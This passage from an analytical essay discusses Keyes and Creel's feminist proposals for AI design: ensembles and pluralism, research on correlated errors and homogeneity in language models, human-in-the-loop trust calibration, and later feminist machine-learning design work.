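The draw suits Keyes and Creel's aim of keeping several perspectives better than their aim of showing them. It preserves variety across many decisions, but each applicant sees only one result and can't tell that another model would have produced a different one.

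### Several explanations of one model

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, propose displaying disagreements between explanations of a single model. Feature importance methods give each input a number for its influence on the output. Developers usually present one method's numbers as the explanation, although methods can differ for good reasons.

A hypothetical lender's model uses income but not postcode, in a city where the two are correlated. One version of the popular explanation method SHAP ignores correlations between inputs, so it gives postcode no importance. Another accounts for them and may give postcode some. A programmer checking the formula would want the first version, while a campaigner asking how the model affects a poor district may learn more from the second.

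Hancox-Li and Kumar imagine an interface that presents several such accounts and helps users see how they differ, but they did not build or test one. In research they cite, many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts without being able to describe what the charts showed. Adding a second chart might make these people more skeptical, or they might misread both.

### Choosing which differences to show

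Region is a crude proxy for perspective. A team in Nairobi may share its methods and funders with a team in London, while two researchers in the same Toronto department may disagree about nearly everything. Dividing the world into regions also involves choices. Keyes and Creel's example groups North America with Western Europe but treats Eastern Europe as a separate category. It gives Asia, which has more than half the world's people, two places, the same number as Eastern Europe.

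Somebody has to make these choices, much as Cyc's engineers decided which theories deserved their own models. Giving users some control helps a little. Information Matters describes LuminaCite, a prototype search tool for papers. Users can move a slider to change how it balances relevance and diversity in its rankings, but its designers have already decided what counts as diverse.

Showing several perspectives can also create false balance. Shuffling results about climate change by opinion on whether people cause the warming would give deniers far more room than their share of the research warrants. Shuffling by region need not misrepresent the science, since researchers on every continent study the same warming.

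Keyes and Creel recognise that showing varied answers is sometimes wrong. They say that people would rightly abandon a diagnostic system that deliberately withheld the most likely condition, and they limit their proposal to systems that shape how people see society and one another. In a footnote, they add that medical recommendations can still benefit from showing choices that depend on values or risk tolerance. This suggests a workable rule of showing several answers where they differ in values or framing, and the best-supported answer where they differ over a fact. But many searches mix the two. Someone who types "climate change" may want the evidence for it or the politics of it, and designers would have to guess which.

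### When every employer turns down the same person

Creel has studied a related problem in decisions about jobs and other opportunities. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), she and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a special moral concern when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, because they can then shut a person out everywhere. A single arbitrary decision, they argue, usually doesn't raise that concern.

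In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and others (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They found that sharing training data reliably made it worse, generally more so for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, which depended largely on the method of adaptation. Toups, Creel and others (2023) studied deployed systems and found that some users get a wrong result from every model available.

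Shared algorithms can hurt employers as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when decision-makers all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used otherwise.

Creel's later work is less concerned with variety among models for its own sake. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Creel and colleagues argue that only variety in the opportunities people actually get is necessary. Variety in algorithms' components, in their evaluation criteria, in the surrounding decision process and among decision-makers are possible means to it. A hundred different algorithms would not provide variety of opportunity if they all turned down the same applicants. In a 2024 paper, Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that fair allocation of scarce resources by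 machine learning often requires some randomness, such as a lottery, which has a clearer purpose in this setting than in search.

The more alike the models are, the less using several of them would help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

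Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all firms used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get none. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models helped a great deal, though far less than independent judgements would have. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuited to the job, since all the firms had the same job description.

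Kim and colleagues also mention Peng and Garg's counterargument that shared algorithms can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from. Applicants who receive no offers don't get this benefit, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of such exclusion.

### How alike language models' answers are

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, and models can agree on a wrong one without sharing a perspective. Open-ended questions come closer to what Keyes and Creel have in mind. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. In the 25 models they report in detail, answers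 from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. They warn that an ensemble of models may therefore provide less diversity than its designers expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question resemble each other even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of such answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity they found.

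The two teams also disagree about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, with the rest scattered over many small groups. This corrects the description of two clusters, but the answers still had little variety, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

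Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compared the models with people, which neither team did. He asked for single words, which avoided the need for embeddings. He put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, usually eight times each. For 20 of the categories, he compared the models' answers with people's first answers in an earlier psychological study. The most common answer made up, on average, 69 per cent of the models' replies and 36 per cent of the people's. "Oak" accounted for 95 per cent of the models' trees and 31 per cent of the people's. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

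The models gave more varied answers than the students when asked to name a country. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models' 820 answers included it twice and were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. The students' answers were obviously situated, unlike the models'.

Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. That holds for short default answers, such as a preference for oak, but models might differ on contested political or moral questions.

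Longer answers differ more in form than in content. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts. Their score is 1 when two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 when they are no more alike than randomly paired answers. The score was 0.91 for overall meaning and 0.81 for the content of individual sentences, but only 0.34 for one measure of shared wording and 0.12 for how answers opened. A user shown several answers could therefore easily mistake different wordings of the same view for different views.

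Researchers disagree about whether the models are converging. Patel and colleagues, in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), found that different companies' models grew closer in meaning over three years of releases, and *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend among 32 models. Qiu and colleagues also found convergence in overall meaning from 2024 to 2026, but the distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly. Parikh found no general trend once he separated small models from large ones. These researchers disagree mostly because they measure different things, and for pluralism the convergence in meaning matters more than new formatting habits.

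The likely causes bear directly on Keyes and Creel's proposal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web text, similar training objectives and similar fine-tuning. In the few open models whose training stages Parikh could examine individually, the largest step towards the common answers came when developers trained a model on example replies. At that stage, the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's replies that matched the whole panel's favourite rose from 23 to 54 per cent. But even before that stage, the model ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 68 per cent of categories.

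An ensemble of commercial assistants is therefore a poor version of Keyes and Creel's separate models, which would differ in their data or categories, not just in who sells them. A group that wanted a language model with its own defaults would have to write its own example replies. It might also need its own text for the earlier training, which takes far more data than most groups have.

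## Keeping people in the decision and matching trust to reliability

A user who sees several models' answers still has to decide what to make of them. Keyes and Creel's last question, "what knowledge?", concerns the kind of knower designers have in mind. Soar's designers based their model of the knower on students who solved problems alone in a laboratory. Adam thought this was a poor ideal for both people and machines.

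### People as second persons

Adam's argument starts from the philosopher Annette Baier, who called human beings "second persons". As Keyes and Creel retell it, children depend on others for years, and this dependence forms the self they grow into. Adults still learn much of what they know from what other people tell them, and teams do things that no member could do alone. Lorraine Code adds that people often don't have to choose between independence and relying on others, because relying on others lets them do more.

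Adam concludes that nobody is a fully self-sufficient knower or ought to try to be one. A system modelled on human intelligence should therefore not assume that its users are self-sufficient or aim to be self-sufficient itself. The conclusion about people is easier to accept than the one about machines. How children come to know things doesn't determine how a calculator should work, and its users don't want to be consulted about the arithmetic. The argument is stronger for systems that judge people's cases, because those people often know facts that the system lacks. For example, a benefits office's file may record that a claimant missed an appointment but not that her bus never came.

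Adam applies the same idea to blame. Many disasters, such as oil spills, are not caused by one person, and she argues that everyone in the system that failed should take collective responsibility. That may be fairer than blaming one person, but the people whose coastline is ruined still need to know who will pay for the damage.

Keyes and Creel add that companies have long sold automation on the promise of removing human discretion. They call the promise false because people do much of the work inside these systems. Even so, it leads people to credit algorithms with special authority, and so to challenge an algorithm's decision less readily than a person's.

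### A program that left the decision to its user

Keyes and Creel's example of a better design is Adam's legal system, which they describe only as giving advice about an injury. According to Adam and Furnival, the program dealt with British sex discrimination law. Furnival wrote it in 1993 for a master's dissertation, using the logic programming language PROLOG. The user built up a description of her case in consultation with the program, which then retrieved similar past cases and advised her on what to do next, but left her to judge whether to proceed. Keyes and Creel say that most legal expert systems of the time instead estimated whether a case would succeed.

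A woman who complained of discrimination had to prove that someone had treated her less favourably than he would have treated a man. Adam and Furnival object that this test measured her against a standard taken from men's lives. They also cite the view that many women had grown up with too little sense of their rights to notice a violation or object to it. The program was therefore meant to help such a woman frame a tentative suspicion as a legal case, without giving her false hope. Adam and Furnival imagined it being used in public libraries, Job Centres and Citizens Advice Bureaux, since the Equal Opportunities Commission had only four regional offices.

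The program was not neutral, even though it left the decision to the user. Suppose ten past cases resemble a user's, and the women won three of them. A program that displays only the three closest matches could show her three victories or three defeats, depending on which features its author uses to judge similarity. Adam and Furnival, who did not claim neutrality, called the program a "feminist" mediator that might help a user recognise "harmless flirtation" as sexual harassment.

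They also accepted that a program could not supply all the background that a lawyer takes for granted, so at some point it would send the user to a human expert. She would rely on the program, the expert and the women who had brought earlier cases, which fits the idea of second persons well. But the prototype was never tested more widely, so nobody knows whether it would have helped women judge their cases better.

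### From seeing failures to disputing them

Keyes and Creel see the same division of labour, in which the program advises and the person decides, in systems with a human in the loop. The term covers people who help train a model by labelling examples or resolving cases it cannot handle, as well as people who make the decision when an automated process pauses for them.

Keyes and Creel argue that people learn from doing either job. A person who works inside a system sees it fail, and if she had thought it nearly infallible, her trust falls to the level its reliability warrants. She then trusts herself more by comparison and becomes readier to dispute the system's outputs. Keyes and Creel hold that trust is good only when it is warranted, so they reject some designers' view that falling trust is a reason to keep people out of the loop. They add that distrust helps keep institutions accountable,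 because suspicious people look for flaws. Their goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability justifies. This can require more trust as well as less, since someone who checks every sum on a calculator by hand trusts it too little.

As evidence for the fall in trust, they cite *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), an experiment in which 153 online workers reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. Boxes on the images supposedly marked faces that an AI system had found, but the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of the 90 images for every participant. For some participants accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds, for some it fell from 90 to 70, and for the rest it stayed at 80.

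One group corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from their corrections. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers later. The correcting group trusted the system less and rated it less accurate, even when it improved. The effects were small. Group membership accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust and 3.5 per cent of the variation in the error of participants' accuracy estimates.

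Both groups judged every image and saw the same number of mistakes. They differed in whether they corrected the mistakes and in what they believed would happen to their answers. The extra distrust therefore did not come from extra evidence about reliability, although Keyes and Creel treat it as what happens when people see a system make mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort and makes it easier to remember, and they regard the extra distrust as a bias.

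A bias can still make people's estimates more accurate. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the group with the lower average estimate is closer to it when the two averages are 88 and 81, but further from it when they are 79 and 70. The statistical tests show that the groups' estimates differed, which fits either case. In a later paper, however, the researchers say that those who made corrections underestimated the accuracy, which counts against calling their distrust calibrated. The trust questionnaire does give Keyes and Creel some support. One of its three statements was that the system's outputs were as good as a highly competent person's. A competent person does not get one image in five wrong when looking for faces, so participants were right to disagree.

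The later paper also weakens the original finding. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. They combined part of the 2020 data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 people, and held the system's accuracy at 80 per cent. The belief made no significant difference. Correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust either, and its effect on estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. Correcting boxes did lead people to take a more negative view of how the system had changed, although it had not changed. The abstract still reports lower trust, but the results don't support that.

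Neither paper measured whether people became more willing to dispute a decision, which is the step that matters most for accountability. The participants had nothing at stake, and their corrections had no effect. In the 2026 paper's image experiment, participants who were told that the system was updating still tended to agree that it correctly used their feedback, with an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale. The researchers deceived them to maintain experimental control, but a company could do the same for its own convenience, making reviewers feel heard even though their feedback changes nothing.

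### When mistakes are rare or hard to see

Face detection is a favourable case for Keyes and Creel, because anyone can spot a missed face. In two further experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had most influenced each choice. The program was right 80 per cent of the time in every round. One experiment had 144 online workers and the other had 94 students. Some participants gave the program no feedback, some corrected its labels and rated its words, and some also chose better words.

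The kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy. But participants' estimates of accuracy rose from the first round to the last, whereas they had fallen in the image experiment, which used an equally accurate system. Participants might have been correcting a low first guess towards 80 per cent, though the researchers interpret the rise as a mistaken belief that the program was improving. They suspect that people adapted to the program's reasoning because the choice of words was open to debate. They also acknowledge that the text program gave more explanation than the image system, which could account for the difference.

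Some control can also raise trust for reasons unrelated to reliability. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. In another study they cite, users who could adjust a tool for recommending citations found the same recommendations more relevant. Keyes and Creel expect involvement to make people more critical, but it may also make them more forgiving. Too little trust can also be dangerous. The 2020 paper describes train operators who disabled alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

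A better system gives its users fewer chances to learn where it fails. Someone who reviews 90 cases from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will meet about 18 mistakes. If she recognises only half of them, she will put its accuracy at 90 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy she should expect fewer than one mistake, and her chance of meeting none is

$$0.99^{90}\approx 0.40.$$

If she then concludes that the system is perfect, she overestimates its accuracy by only one percentage point. But if all the mistakes fall on a group that makes up 2 per cent of the cases, the system is wrong about half of that group, and her 90 cases will include fewer than two of its members on average. Cyc's speeding rule had the same weakness. An advice centre that hears from many people in the group might notice the pattern long before she does. Adam's point about relational knowledge is more convincing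 here than the hope that each reviewer will learn enough from her own experience.

Some reasons to keep people involved don't depend on frequent mistakes. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, describe a classifier that D'Ignazio designed with activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. It saves the activists time by finding relevant news articles. The activists refused to automate the work fully, partly because they thought no single definition of feminicide would fit everywhere. They also saw the work as a way to honour and remember the dead. Greater accuracy would not resolve either objection. Klein and D'Ignazio report that human rights monitoring groups around the world have taken up the tool.

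### Building models together and examining their outputs

Keyes and Creel want more people to have experience making models, not just checking them. They point to feminist makerspaces and hackathons, where people build things and learn about technology together, and propose similar spaces for creating and deploying machine-learning models. They quote Susan Leigh Star, who studied the systems that keep organisations running, as saying that infrastructure is "invisible until breakdown". But the people who keep it working see it all the time. On this view, someone who has chosen the labels for a classifier and watched it fail would be less likely to defer to the next one she encounters.

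They concede that such spaces have their own inequalities of gender, race and class. What people learn from a small model also may not carry over to a large one. A volunteer whose own classifier failed on a third of her photographs has learned that somebody chooses the categories and that the choice matters, but not how often a hospital's system fails, and she might trust that system too little. The workshops would therefore be better at teaching people which questions to ask than at calibrating their trust.

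Keyes and Creel draw on Louise Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics* (2020) to address failures that nobody foresees. Amoore argues that full transparency is impossible and that some uncertainty about outcomes is unavoidable, in AI as in human relations. She recommends examining the "aperture" of the algorithm, the point at which its many parameters and layers reduce to a single output. For example, a welfare agency might investigate everyone whose fraud score is above 0.60, and its model might give a claimant a score of 0.62. The claimant would learn almost nothing from seeing every parameter, but she could learn more by asking why the agency predicts fraud rather than unmet need, who set the threshold at 0.60, and what would have happened under a different model.

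Keyes and Creel hope that people inside a system will be able to see these points of reduction, at least partly. Whether they can depends on their place in the process. A caseworker who receives a list of names marked "investigate" sees only the result of the reduction and none of the alternatives. She would need the scores, the cut-off and perhaps a rival model's results. Hancox-Li and Kumar imagine an interface that would similarly show several explanations side by side. She would also need the authority to stop an investigation, which an interface can't give her.

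### Feminist design after the paper

Later feminist work on machine learning shares many of Keyes and Creel's aims but mostly takes other routes. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*, start with the designers. In a series of workshops in 2021, participants took up one feminist concept a day while inventing speculative machine-learning systems:

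- *Situating* meant examining their own standpoint and asking which communities they felt accountable to.
- *Figuring* used imagined figures, such as Donna Haraway's cyborg, to bring out the assumptions and power relations behind a technology.
- *Diffraction* meant reading one body of thought through another, which they used to relate a system to its institutions and cultural norms.
- *Critical fabulation* meant writing stories from viewpoints that the usual accounts leave out.

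Klumbytė and colleagues report that the discussions moved from fairness towards justice. The exercises come before any choice between federated learning and an ensemble, so they could help a group work out who decides what the system is for, a question Keyes and Creel leave open. But the participants designed speculative systems, and Klumbytė and colleagues did not test whether the exercises help people build better ones.

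Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, go into the mathematics instead. Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief. An analyst starts with a belief about an unknown quantity θ, called the prior, and revises it in the light of data *Y*:

$$p(\theta\mid Y)=\frac{p(Y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(Y)}.$$

Schindler and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from people with direct experience of a problem, whom they would treat as experts on it. To illustrate the method, they take the ten most common words in the nine other articles of their journal issue and use each word's total count to predict how many of the articles contain it. Ordinary regression draws one line through the data, while their Bayesian version produces a distribution of lines. They plot 500 of these lines and argue that the distribution undermines the authority of the single line.

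Such a display could help with calibrated trust, because it shows users some of a model's uncertainty before it makes a mistake. It cannot show them all of it. The Bayesian lines have an average slope of 0.030 and an average intercept of 1.065. The word "probability" occurs 331 times, so the average line predicts that it appears in

$$0.030\times 331+1.065\approx 11$$

articles, although there are only nine. The example is a toy, which Schindler and colleagues chose for illustration, but all 500 lines are straight, and their spread cannot warn anyone that a straight line is the wrong shape. They raise a broader version of this worry themselves: however many lines a graph contains, its grid still imposes a single frame and leaves out whatever does not readily become a number.

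Of these three works, only Klein and D'Ignazio's cites "Artificial Knowing Otherwise". The paper is absent from Klumbytė and colleagues' reference list and from the notes to *Situated Bayes*, though three works are too few to measure its reception. Klein and D'Ignazio cite it for a historical point, crediting Keyes and Creel with reminding readers that Adam had used feminist epistemology to challenge AI's claims to universality. In their own discussion of pluralism, Klein and D'Ignazio recommend designing systems with the people affected and treating AI as public infrastructure, but don't mention federated learning or ensembles. They also warn that the data and computing power needed to train large language models make it much harder for small groups to take part.
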